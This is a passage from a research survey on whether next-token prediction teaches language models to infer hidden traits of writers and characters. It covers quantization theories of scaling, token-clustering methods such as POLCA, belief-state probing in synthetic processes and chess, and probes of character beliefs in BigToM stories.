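Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on some tokens in ordinary text dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Borrowing from genetics, they call a token monogenic if one quantum determines how well a model predicts it, and polygenic if several do. A word like "scheme" in a letter to the editor would probably be polygenic, because predicting it well requires inferring that a noun comes next, that the letter is about a plan, and that the writer dislikes the plan.

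Even the tokens that seem to depend on one skill are uncertain cases, because the study used only one trained model of each size and some of the sharp drops in loss could be noise. Michaud and colleagues say that checking this would take several training runs at each size.

The theory divides the loss cleanly among skills, or quanta, only when each token needs just one. For tokens that need several, Michaud and colleagues suppose that the contributions add up, but they may not. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 32 artificial tasks that each combined two yes-or-no facts, one specific to the task and one shared with several other tasks. Each fact was true half the time, and the answer was "no" only if both were true.

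A network that can't work out either fact has a loss of 0.81 bits on such a task. If it can work out only one, the loss is 0.50 bits, and if it can work out both, the loss is zero. In the task that Minniti and colleagues examined closely, the network learned the specific fact early and its loss settled near 0.50 bits. It learned the shared fact more than 10,000 training steps later, and the loss then fell to nearly zero.

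The two facts matter equally to the answer, but whichever one the model learns first lowers the loss by 0.31 bits, and the other lowers it by 0.50. So even if a model's knowledge came in discrete pieces, the loss might not divide into fixed shares.

Minniti and colleagues also replaced the ordering of quanta by frequency. In their account, the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to its difficulty divided by the share of examples that need it, and the difficulty depends on what the network can already do. A skill that builds on another may be quick to learn once the network has learned the other.

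Networks don't always learn this way, however. In another experiment, the answers to some tasks ("children") were defined in terms of the answers to others ("parents"). When the child tasks came up 1.1 times as often as their parents, the networks learned the parent first in all 96 cases. When the child tasks came up five times as often, the networks learned the child first in 73 of the 96.

A model might similarly learn what kind of person writes a certain kind of letter and use that to predict many words, or it might learn each common telltale phrase directly. Which it does may depend on how often the phrases occur. *Neural Dynamics* gives no evidence about this because its experiments used bit strings and number names, not ordinary prose.

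### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Researchers have to infer a real model's quanta from its behavior, which Michaud and colleagues did using gradients. The gradient for a token shows, for each parameter, how the loss on that token would change if the parameter changed slightly. If a model uses the same internal machinery to predict two tokens, changes to the same parameters should help or hurt both, so their gradients should point in similar directions.

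They used the smallest model they had tested, which has 19 million parameters apart from its embeddings (the tables that convert between tokens and vectors). They took 10,000 tokens from a test set that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, leaving out tokens it could get right by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text. They then compared the gradients for every pair of tokens and sorted the tokens into 400 groups.

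Many of the groups made sense. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason. Some were more abstract. In one, the model continued a numbered sequence, so the predicted tokens were all different numbers.

The theory also predicts that if we rank the groups by size and plot size against rank on logarithmic scales, the slope will be −(α+1), or about −1.08. The measured slope was about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they consider the two slopes compatible.

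This agreement is weak support, because the theory is very sensitive to the slope. The thousand most common skills would cover 46 percent of tokens at a slope of −1.08 but 83 percent at −1.24. The method also found a slope of about −1.1 on the artificial bit-string task, where the true value was −1.4.

The groups are also limited as evidence about shares of the loss. Michaud and colleagues chose tokens with almost no loss left, partly because a model must be able to predict a token before anyone can study how it does so. A group's size shows how many of these easy tokens depend on a skill, but not how much the skill reduced their loss. It also doesn't cover tokens that the model predicts only moderately well, which make up much of any text.

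### Splitting one token's loss by direction

Grouping whole tokens works badly if most tokens need several skills, because each token can be in only one group. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) addresses this with POLCA, a method that splits the change in each token's loss into parts before any grouping.

Training moves a model's weights through a space with one dimension per parameter. POLCA picks a few dozen directions in that space, mainly those in which the loss curves most sharply at various points in training. Between two checkpoints, the change in a token's loss is approximately

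change in loss ≈ Σ (slope of the token's loss along the direction) × (distance moved along it)

POLCA sums the changes in loss along the chosen directions, with a correction for curvature. If a token's loss falls by 0.05 nats between two checkpoints, movement along one direction might account for a fall of 0.08 and movement along another for a rise of 0.03. POLCA adds up these contributions over training, which gives each token a curve for each direction. It then groups tokens whose curves for a given direction have similar shapes, so one token can belong to different groups in different directions.

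Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 347 + 285, for example, getting the tens digit requires carrying a 1 from 7 + 5. When they grouped the answer digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups separated digits by place, such as hundreds from tens, but carries made up at most 51 percent of any group. With POLCA, one group was 97 percent carries and contained about three-quarters of all the carries that the method had sorted. The model had learned to carry at a fairly definite time, which the ordinary loss curves did not show.

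The choice of directions mattered less than we might expect. With random directions, the best group was still 90 percent carries, though they revealed far fewer sudden changes late in training. A direction in POLCA is therefore better understood as a useful way to view the loss than as a separate skill.

The next test used a 40-million-parameter transformer that Kangaslahti and colleagues trained on English Wikipedia. Along one direction, they found a group in which the model predicted "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another, they found one group of phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and a second group of similar-looking phrases that were items in a list. As the loss on one of these two groups fell, the loss on the other tended to rise somewhat. This looks more like a trade-off between two similar patterns than like learning two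 separate skills.

### Steps or slopes?

Kangaslahti and colleagues take the sudden changes as support for the view that learning consists of many breakthroughs, and that a model typically either knows a concept or doesn't. The main alternative is that models improve gradually at everything. In one such theory, which Michaud and colleagues credit to Sharma and Kaplan, a network approximates a smooth function over data that vary in only a limited number of dimensions, and a larger network fits the function more accurately. This also leads to a power law, so the shape of the loss curve can't show which view is right.

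Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. They accept that it may be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process than to assume that most tokens depend on many hidden steps. With enough small steps, the two views become very hard to tell apart. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* combines both views in a single theory, in which models fit a function smoothly and also learn separate subtasks in sequence.

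The study by Minniti and colleagues gives some idea of how closely a model built on this assumption can match a transformer. They trained a small transformer to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. From its checkpoints they extracted 13 candidate quanta, each of which either applied fully to a prediction or not at all. A simpler model built from these quanta chose the same next word as the transformer 85 percent of the time.

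The all-or-nothing units accounted for 45 to 53 percent of the variation in how much training helped each prediction, depending on the layer. The same number of units accounted for 75 to 79 percent when they could take any value, positive or negative. Some gap was inevitable, because the freer method gives the best possible fit for a given number of units. But number naming should suit all-or-nothing units better than most text does, because it follows a short, exact procedure. Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many half-learned routines.

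Reading a writer's opinion from the wording could easily be such a skill. In the earlier example of 50 politically slanted words, a model might learn the slants one at a time and only later combine them into a single estimate of the writer's side. It is unclear whether this counts as 50 quanta, one quantum or a smooth improvement, and at what point the model began to model the writer.

Whether the loss can be divided among skills, however, depends more on whether their effects add up than on whether models learn them suddenly. A skill has a definite share, even if the model learns it gradually, when it lowers the loss by the same amount whatever else the model can do. If the same tokens need two skills, neither has a definite share, however suddenly they appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) similarly criticizes the quantization approach for usually treating skills as independent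 and additive and leaving largely unexplored how they build on each other. Predictions of most individual tokens improve at several model sizes, so the simple version of the theory probably describes only a minority of the text.

### Do any of the clusters concern beliefs or intentions?

The methods have nevertheless produced hundreds of groups of tokens, which we can check for signs of writer modeling. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) applied a similar kind of clustering to Pythia-70M and automatically found thousands more. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, used a different measure of similarity. They made small random changes to the weights of Pythia-14M and recorded how the behavior of each attention head varied together with the loss on each token. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens.) They then grouped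 tokens with similar patterns, which produced 510 clusters from 780,000 tokens. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90 percent of their members.

| Study | Model | Some of the groups found |
|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Pythia, 19 million parameters without embeddings | Next number in a sequence |
| Michaud and colleagues | TinyStories model, 33 million | "Time" after "Once upon a"; an object named earlier in the story; the quotation mark that opens a character's reply |
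| Kangaslahti and colleagues | Wikipedia model, 40 million | "To" or "from" after a first clause; phrases that rename a noun |
| *Sparse Feature Circuits* | Pythia-70M | Continuing an ordered series; copying what followed the same token earlier |
| Gordon and colleagues | Pythia-14M | Closing tags in web code; "thus" and "therefore"; "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject |

Almost all of these groups concern grammar, format or repetition. The group of opening quotation marks involves characters, since the model predicts that someone is about to speak, but it can predict this from the preceding words "her mom said" without any insight into the mother.

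The cluster closest to intention contains "will", "must", "should" and "would". These words are more likely to have ended up together because they fit the same slot in a sentence than because they express plans and obligations. Grouping predictions by what the subject wants would give a reason to separate "will" from "must", since intending to do something is different from having to do it.

These examples are only a selection, so other clusters may depend on a belief or a goal. The clusters are also hard to interpret. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* notes that the quanta these methods discover often don't match skills that people can recognize, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* calls evaluating its clusters an open problem. A cluster of seemingly unrelated words might have a common cause that nobody has thought of.

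Still, the results are some evidence against the idea that many of small models' confident predictions depend on modeling the writer's mind. If 5% of the 10,000 easy tokens in the gradient study had depended on the writer's goals, that would have been 500 tokens, and at least a few of the 400 groups would probably have reflected that dependence. This evidence barely applies to larger models, because all the models in the table are tiny by current standards, and one with 14 million parameters may be too small to learn much beyond grammar and common phrases.

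Gordon and colleagues also checked larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found that the clusters from the smallest model still held together. When they searched for clusters directly in the larger models, they found fewer, between 241 and 358. One explanation they suggest is that larger models respond to more patterns at once, which makes the clusters harder to separate. If so, the method is less sensitive in larger models, where we would expect writer modeling to be better developed.

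### Why a small but widespread benefit is hard to find

Knowing who is writing could make many words slightly easier to predict, but it rarely settles the next word the way "Once upon a" settles "time". Suppose that modeling the writer saves 0.01 nats on half of all tokens, and that a piece of grammar saves 1 nat on one token in 200. Each lowers the average loss by 0.005 nats. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, the grammar would give the same large improvement on 50 tokens, which is twice the average size of the groups in the gradient study. Modeling the writer would improve predictions on 5,000 tokens, each by too little to notice individually.

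The selection of tokens makes this worse. To be selected, a token must have a loss below 0.1 nats, which means the model must give it a probability above 0.905. In the earlier corpus of drug reviews, writer A uses "safe" with a probability of 0.9, so a model that knows for certain that A is writing still has a loss of 0.105 nats when "safe" comes up. That token just misses the cutoff, even though the model's prediction can't be improved by knowing more about who is writing. The rule against copied sequences could also remove tokens where a writer repeats a favorite phrase, which is where the writer's habits are easiest to exploit.

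The comparison of gradients has the same bias. Imagine two tokens whose gradients each have a large part of length 1, from unrelated grammatical skills, and a small part of length 0.1 that they share because both benefit from the same inference about the writer. The cosine similarity of the gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, is

0.1² / (1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.01

Two tokens that share the grammatical skill instead have a similarity of about 0.99. Any reasonable method would group them together and ignore the writer.

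Gordon and colleagues' procedure also favors distinct skills. It starts from a random token and searches for a group with many links inside it and few to other tokens. Most tokens form one dense mass with no clear boundaries, which the procedure rejects, so the clusters come from the edges of that mass. Each token belongs to at most one cluster, and Gordon and colleagues point out that a token with several overlapping causes may end up in a cluster for only one of them. Tokens that are a little easier to predict from knowledge of the writer, and much easier from other information, could be in the mass or in clusters named after something else.

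POLCA should do better, since it can separate a small contribution from a large one if they lie along different directions. But the Wikipedia experiment set a minimum group size of 300 out of 12,600 tokens, so it could only detect skills that helped at least one token in 42. If the reviewers' judgments of drugs make up one token in 200, as assumed earlier, the sample would contain only 63 of them, too few to form a group.

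The labels are even more restrictive. Kangaslahti and colleagues labeled groups automatically by the parts of speech of the predicted token and the three tokens before it, and considered only directions that had at least one group with a simple label. Of the 26 directions that lowered the average loss, 22 had such a group. A group of words that hostile writers prefer would include nouns, verbs and adjectives after many kinds of phrases, so it would have no simple label even if POLCA had found it perfectly. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that their labels miss many skills that people would recognize.

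To find a widespread skill, researchers would have to start from the writers instead of the tokens. They could take letters from known opponents and supporters of the plan and average the gradients within each camp. Over 10,000 tokens, unrelated grammatical parts of length 1 would largely cancel, leaving an average of about 0.01, while a shared part of length 0.1 would remain. The researchers would still have to match the letters for topic and style, which also differ between camps. They would also need to know what the writers thought from a source other than the text, which is much easier when they create the writers themselves.

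## Do models infer an agent's hidden traits when prediction depends on them?

When researchers generate the training text themselves, they know what produced each document and can check whether a model has inferred it. The model trains only on predicting the next token. If it tracks the hidden cause and an untrained copy doesn't, then training on prediction was enough for it to learn the cause.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

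Andreas's artificial encyclopedia is the simplest case. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including propositions that contradict each other. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions drawn at random from that author's beliefs. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without author labels.

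A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, then identified the author type from the fifth token of new articles with 98 percent accuracy, which is probably about the best possible. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each proposition is one token, a type O author has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing the first five propositions from the same set. Those articles look as if an A or B author wrote them, so an ideal reader would be right 97.9 percent of the time.

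The network also used what it had inferred. When Andreas started it from the average activations for type A articles, it generated type A propositions 89 percent of the time.

The incentive to learn this was very strong. On the same assumptions, knowing that an author is type A halves the number of possible propositions, which saves 0.69 nats per proposition. The inference was also easy, because it only requires counting how many propositions came from each set.

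### A hidden process with three states

Unlike an author's type, which stays fixed for a whole article, a writer's mood or immediate aim can change from one sentence to the next. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied a hidden cause that also changes over time. They used a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Their main example, Mess3, has three states and emits the letters A, B and C. The process stays in the same state 90 percent of the time, and each state emits one letter most often, with a probability of 0.77.

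A reader who knows these probabilities but sees only the letters can keep track of how likely each state is. These three probabilities are the belief state. (The belief here is the reader's, about the process, and has nothing to do with what a writer believes.) Write η for the current belief state, and T(x) for the table of probabilities that the process emits letter x while moving from one given state to another. After seeing x, the reader updates the belief state to

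η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

Suppose the three states start out equally likely. If the first letter is A, the state that favors A becomes 85 percent likely. If the second letter is B, that probability falls to 36 percent, and the state that favors B rises to 59 percent. The expected loss on the next letter is 1.10 nats for a reader with no context, 0.86 for one who has seen one letter, and 0.69 for one who knows the current state.

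A belief state for Mess3 consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where the possible belief states form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3's output and recorded its activations, which are lists of 64 numbers, for every possible input. They then used linear regression to find the plane in this 64-dimensional space that best matched the ideal belief states. The activations projected onto that plane reproduced the fractal.

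Regression can find a pattern where there is none, so they repeated it with the belief states shuffled across inputs, and the fractal collapsed to a point. They also fitted the regression on 20 percent of the inputs, and it still worked on the other 80 percent.

The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the activations matched the ideal belief states more accurately as the model's loss approached the theoretical minimum. Both improve with training, so this correlation doesn't show how much the loss would rise without the belief state.

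Mess3 is also limited as a test because its belief states can be calculated from the probabilities of the next letter, which any good predictor must have anyway. Shai and colleagues therefore tried a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor has to remember it to predict the third. In the trained transformer, distances between activations closely matched distances between ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The model was keeping information that would help only later. A model predicting a newspaper column would have to do the same if the first paragraph revealed the writer's dislike of the mayor and that dislike mattered only in the last paragraph.

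However, low loss doesn't require the linear form. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the second process perfectly, but its belief states don't appear in linear form. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that the linear form does appear in trained recurrent networks as well as in transformers.

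### Many sources and many traits

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to corpora with many sources. In the main example, each document is a series of flips of one coin from a bag of coins with different biases, and the model has to infer from the flips which coin produced them. Transformers trained on such documents came close to the ideal loss at each position. For a fair coin, the model's expected loss rose at first, because the first few flips made the coin look biased.

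With many evenly spaced possible biases, an ideal predictor's loss after ℓ flips is about 1/(2ℓ) nats higher than that of a predictor that knows the coin's bias, or 0.05 nats after 10 flips and 0.001 after 500. A predictor that ignored the earlier flips would lose 0.69 nats per flip, and one that knew the bias would lose 0.50 on average. In a document of 1,000 flips, the removal share is therefore large, because inferring the bias saves about 0.19 nats per flip, while the information share is tiny, because telling an ideal predictor the bias saves only about 0.003.

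Riechers and colleagues expect the same process to narrow down a text's language, then its genre, its author and the author's attitude. But their proof covers only models that minimize the loss. Real models don't reach the minimum, and the theory doesn't determine which of these inferences they will have learned when training ends.

A real writer also has many traits. Twenty yes-or-no traits have about a million combinations, and a model could hardly keep a separate probability for each. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data showed there were five. Tracking every combination would take 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately would take 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the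 variation in activations.

The researchers then replaced some tokens at random, so the separate probabilities were no longer enough for the best predictions. The models still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps and expanded them only later. For a while, their representation was simpler than the one that gives the lowest loss. If language models learn about writers in the same way, they might learn individual opinions well before they learn which opinions tend to go together.

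### Hidden processes in large models

All of these transformers were trained on the same process they were tested on. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave six existing open models, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The team designed 30 of the 40 processes, so those were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

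The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off. From that point, linear probes could read the belief states from the activations, with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief state encoded in the activations with a different one, the predictions moved toward what the new state implied. Inserting a random belief state didn't have this effect.

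The probe scores overstate how well the models used their belief states. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models, typically predicted only about as well as a rule that looks at the last three to five letters. The probes also scored surprisingly well on strings in which each letter depended on at most the previous letter. Balcells and colleagues add that their edits may have worked mainly by changing the next-letter probabilities that a belief state contains.

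Few web pages are 5,000 tokens long, but that comparison underestimates the models. They had to learn an unfamiliar process and find its current state at the same time. With web text, a model has already learned the kinds of writers during pretraining and only has to infer which kind wrote the page.

### Truthful and untruthful agents

Honesty is closer to a mental trait than a coin's bias is. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, trained a small transformer on equations, each labeled with the agent that wrote it. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80 percent of the time, and untruthful agents at most 20 percent.

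One experiment had seven agents and four operators. Three of the agents appeared with the fourth operator, and two of these were consistently truthful and one consistently untruthful. The other four agents never appeared with it. For them, the model expected a true answer on the fourth operator from an agent who had been truthful on the other three, and a false answer from one who had been untruthful.

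Joshi and colleagues also trained models on data in which those three agents were each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap. The models no longer generalized in a clear pattern. They predicted false answers even from the most truthful of the four agents, because the agent most similar to it was untruthful on the fourth operator. A model can therefore learn honesty as a general trait if each person in its data is consistently honest or consistently dishonest, but the training objective alone won't teach it that trait otherwise.

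The model seemed to compute both the true and the false answer before choosing one. Just before the answer, probes could decode the true result from its activations with 92 to 100 percent accuracy and the false result with 79 to 96 percent, whichever kind of agent was writing. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were far less accurate.

If the two groups are equally common, knowing an agent's group reduces the loss by about 0.37 nats per answer, as much as knowing for certain which of the two drug reviewers is writing. But the agent's name came first, so the model didn't have to infer who was writing. It only had to learn what each name implied.

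The same researchers also tested Alpaca, a language model tuned to follow instructions. A probe could partly predict from a question alone whether Alpaca would answer truthfully, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 65 percent. They suggest that the probe was detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it, both of which are visible in the wording.

### A hidden trait in ordinary English

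In all these artificial corpora, the model had little to learn besides the hidden cause. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid such a cause in English text. Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, wrote 400,000 passages of 256 tokens while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions, each corresponding to an unrelated feature. The directions formed a ring, and every 20 tokens or so the active direction changed to one of its two neighbors. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the passages alone.

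A linear readout of the new model's activations identified the active direction for 57.7 percent of tokens, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing and 76.2 percent for an ideal observer with full access to the altered Gemma. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached about 52 percent on the same passages, so the new model gained relatively little from learning the order of the ring. Even a model trained on text from the unaltered Gemma did better than chance, since the eight features also occur in normal writing.

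Jerpelea estimates that each token carried 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the active direction. If that is the mutual information, a predictor told the direction would save the same amount on each token. That saving would be smaller than in Mess3, where knowing the state saves a reader with no context 0.40 nats per letter, but at least 50 times the 0.001 nats per token saved by knowing the drug reviewer. Jerpelea did not report how much the inference lowered the model's loss or test whether the model's predictions depended on it.

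### How strong are the players?

Chess skill is the only hidden trait in these experiments that belongs to real people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers with 25 and 50 million parameters on 16 million games from Lichess. The models' input was only the moves, written as strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and they predicted the next character.

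Karvonen then trained probes to tell whether the player with the white pieces had an Elo rating, the standard measure of strength, below 1550 or above 2050. They were right for 90.5 percent of players with the larger model and 88.6 percent with the smaller one. With untrained models they were right about 70 percent of the time, so a probe can infer a good deal about skill from the moves even when the network has learned nothing. The test left out players rated between 1550 and 2050, who are the majority. When a probe had to estimate the rating itself, it was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for an untrained model.

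To test whether the models used this information, Karvonen subtracted each model's average activations in games by weak players from its average activations in games by strong players. Adding the resulting skill direction to the activations should make a model predict stronger moves, and subtracting it should make the model predict weaker ones. The table gives win rates, in percent, against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish.

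| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 50 million parameters, 20 random moves first | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 25 million parameters, 20 random moves first | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Subtracting the direction may have lowered the win rate partly by damaging the models, although they still made legal moves more than 98 percent of the time. Damage can't explain why adding the direction more than doubled the larger model's win rate after a random opening. The probe classified 99.4 percent of the games with random openings as played by weak players. The most likely explanation is that the models could play better but predicted poor moves because the game so far looked like weak players' play.

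Karvonen doesn't report how much the skill estimate lowers the loss, and we can't infer it from the win rates. A model that predicted a weak player's moves perfectly would have a very low loss but lose most of its games.

Other chess models use ratings without measuring how much they improve prediction. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) put both players' ratings at the start of every game, and their model's top prediction matched the human move 55.7 percent of the time. They varied the model's size and its training data, but never withheld the ratings. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) trained a separate n-gram model for each skill level, chose the one with the lowest total loss on a player's moves, and used it to predict that player's moves. This was more accurate than always taking the most confident prediction from any of the models,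 but that comparison doesn't measure the improvement over a single model trained on players of all skill levels.

Chess would be a good place to measure both shares. Training the same model with and without player ratings would show how much the ratings reduce loss at each stage of a game. Erasing the skill direction from a model like Karvonen's and measuring the change in its loss on human games would show how much it relies on its own estimate of skill.

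### What carries over to web text

The experiments show that next-token prediction can teach a model to infer a hidden cause that nobody has labeled. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens with web text, because most of the researchers chose causes that greatly improve prediction when inferred. Mess3's hidden state affects every letter, and knowing it removes more than a third of the loss of a reader with no context. Chess skill is a natural trait, but it too affects nearly every move, and all the players have the same goal. Most of a writer's opinions, by contrast, affect only a few words on a page.

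The hidden causes in these experiments also had few possible values. Mess3 has three states and Jerpelea's ring has eight, while there is no obvious limit to how writers can differ. Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a model's activations have, so a model would have to compress it. Nobody knows what information it would discard. If training keeps the information that reduces loss the most, a model should be more likely to keep a text's language and topic than its writer's private motives.

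Finally, the causes were easy to infer from the context. In Mess3, a single letter makes the correct state 85 percent likely, and the equations came with their authors' names. In Jerpelea's experiment, where the evidence was weaker and the model also had to learn English, the model only partly recovered the cause.

Writers in these corpora also have simpler beliefs than real writers and state them more directly. An author in the encyclopedia writes propositions chosen at random from a list of their beliefs, so knowing the list is enough to know which sentences they could write. Andreas acknowledges that real people write to achieve something, and that their beliefs are too complicated to list. A lobbyist may believe one thing and write another, and a teacher may leave out what the class already knows. To predict their words, a model would have to combine the writer's beliefs with their goals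 and audience, which none of these experiments required.

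## Do pretrained models represent what characters believe?

Novels, news reports and court records often describe people who disagree about the facts. Representing what a mistaken character believes, as well as what is true, can help a model predict what that character will say next. Stories suit experiments on this because the researchers who write them know what each character believes.

Like the story of Linda and David, these experiments provide more evidence about characters than about writers. Many also used models tuned to follow instructions. This tuning may add abilities that the models didn't learn from next-token prediction, so only results from base models are evidence of what pretraining rewards.

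### Reading a belief and changing it

Researchers usually start by training a linear probe to predict from a model's activations whether a character believes a statement. If the probe predicts correctly on new stories, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form.

Decoding a character's belief from a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. In Karvonen's chess experiment, probes could often distinguish strong players from weak ones even in untrained networks. A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies the belief, such as the words "did not see".

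Causal interventions test whether a model uses the activations that appear to encode a character's belief. Researchers change those activations and check whether the model's answer changes as it should if they encode the belief. In steering, researchers add a fixed vector to the activations. In an interchange intervention, they replace the activations with those from another story. A successful intervention shows that the answer can depend on those activations, although a large change may put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text.

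### Noor and the milk pitcher

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories from the BigToM dataset. In one, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers gave Mistral-7B-Instruct each version followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and recorded the activations of every attention head at the last token.

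They trained two probes on each attention head. One predicted whether Noor would accept the statement, and the other whether an all-knowing reader would. The reader probes were accurate on many heads. The Noor probes did no better than guessing on most heads, but exceeded 80 percent accuracy on a group of heads in the middle layers.

Noor's view depends on both whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap, and neither fact helps predict it without the other. The case of the writer who may be lying has the same structure. A linear probe can only add up evidence, so it could not have worked out Noor's view from the two facts separately. The model itself must have combined them to some extent, but this doesn't show whether later layers used the result.

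When asked what Noor believed and given two options, Mistral chose correctly 95 percent of the time if she had seen the swap and 33 percent of the time if she had missed it. When she had missed it, the model mostly chose the option that matched what had really happened, even though some of its attention heads carried a better estimate of her belief.

The researchers then steered the heads whose probes were most accurate. They tried a random direction, each probe's direction, and the direction of a third probe that picked out statements Noor accepts and the reader rejects. They repeated this with DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Both" is the percentage of stories in which the model got both versions right.

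| Direction | Mistral: saw swap | Mistral: missed it | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: saw swap | DeepSeek: missed it | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Character accepts | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Reader rejects | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Character accepts, reader rejects | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

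A bias towards outdated answers can't fully explain Mistral's improvement, because a model that always gave the outdated answer would never get both versions right. DeepSeek's improvement looks much more like such a bias, because its accuracy rose by 27 points when the character missed the change but fell by 10 when the character saw it. It also got both versions right slightly less often than with a random direction.

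The direction that worked best on Mistral also changed the model's answers to other kinds of question. Its accuracy in predicting what a character with a false belief would do next rose from 30 to 40 percent. This is evidence that the direction represents something more general than the wording of one question. But both models had been tuned, so the experiment doesn't show whether pretraining produced the direction.

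### Larger models and tuned models

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, ran similar probes on 12 models, including base models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. The probes easily decoded an all-knowing reader's view, with 95 percent accuracy even on the 70-million-parameter Pythia and close to 100 percent on larger models. A model may be able to get this right by doing little more than comparing the statement with the sentence about the swap.

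The character's view was much harder to decode. The best probes reached about 60 percent accuracy on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia and about 80 percent on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Bortoletto and colleagues think the gap probably comes from training data, since Llama-2 had trained on nearly seven times as many tokens. Among base models in each family, each doubling in size raised accuracy by roughly the same amount.

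The limited ability of a model with 12 billion parameters to track characters' beliefs is only weak evidence that this skill does little to lower the loss, because a skill can also arrive late if it is hard or builds on other skills. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) reports that Pythia and OLMo-2 models generally get the facts of a situation right before they pass false belief tasks, which fits the possibility that tracking beliefs builds on other skills.

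Tuning raised probe accuracy by up to 29 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 26 for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, but only marginally for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. The tuned 7-billion Llama-2 overtook the 13-billion base model. Tuning may have taught the smaller models to work out beliefs, or it may have made information they already had readable by a linear probe.

A probe on the largest model has more than 16,000 adjustable parameters, enough to memorize many arbitrary labels. Bortoletto and colleagues therefore trained probes on shuffled labels, and these performed at chance on all the models. They also trained probes on activations compressed to a few of their main dimensions, and these probes kept most of the accuracy.

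These controls make memorization an unlikely explanation for the Llama-2 results. They show little about Pythia, because its probes weren't much better than chance on the real labels either. Shuffling also can't rule out a superficial cue that accompanies the right answer in every story, since it destroys that cue along with everything else.

Small changes to the prompt, such as adding ten random tokens or an irrelevant second statement before the statement being tested, lowered the accuracy of the probes for the character's view. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story didn't help, although the researchers had expected it to. Accuracy rose when the story stated outright what the character believed at first. The probes for the all-knowing reader stayed at about 95 percent accuracy or higher under all these changes.

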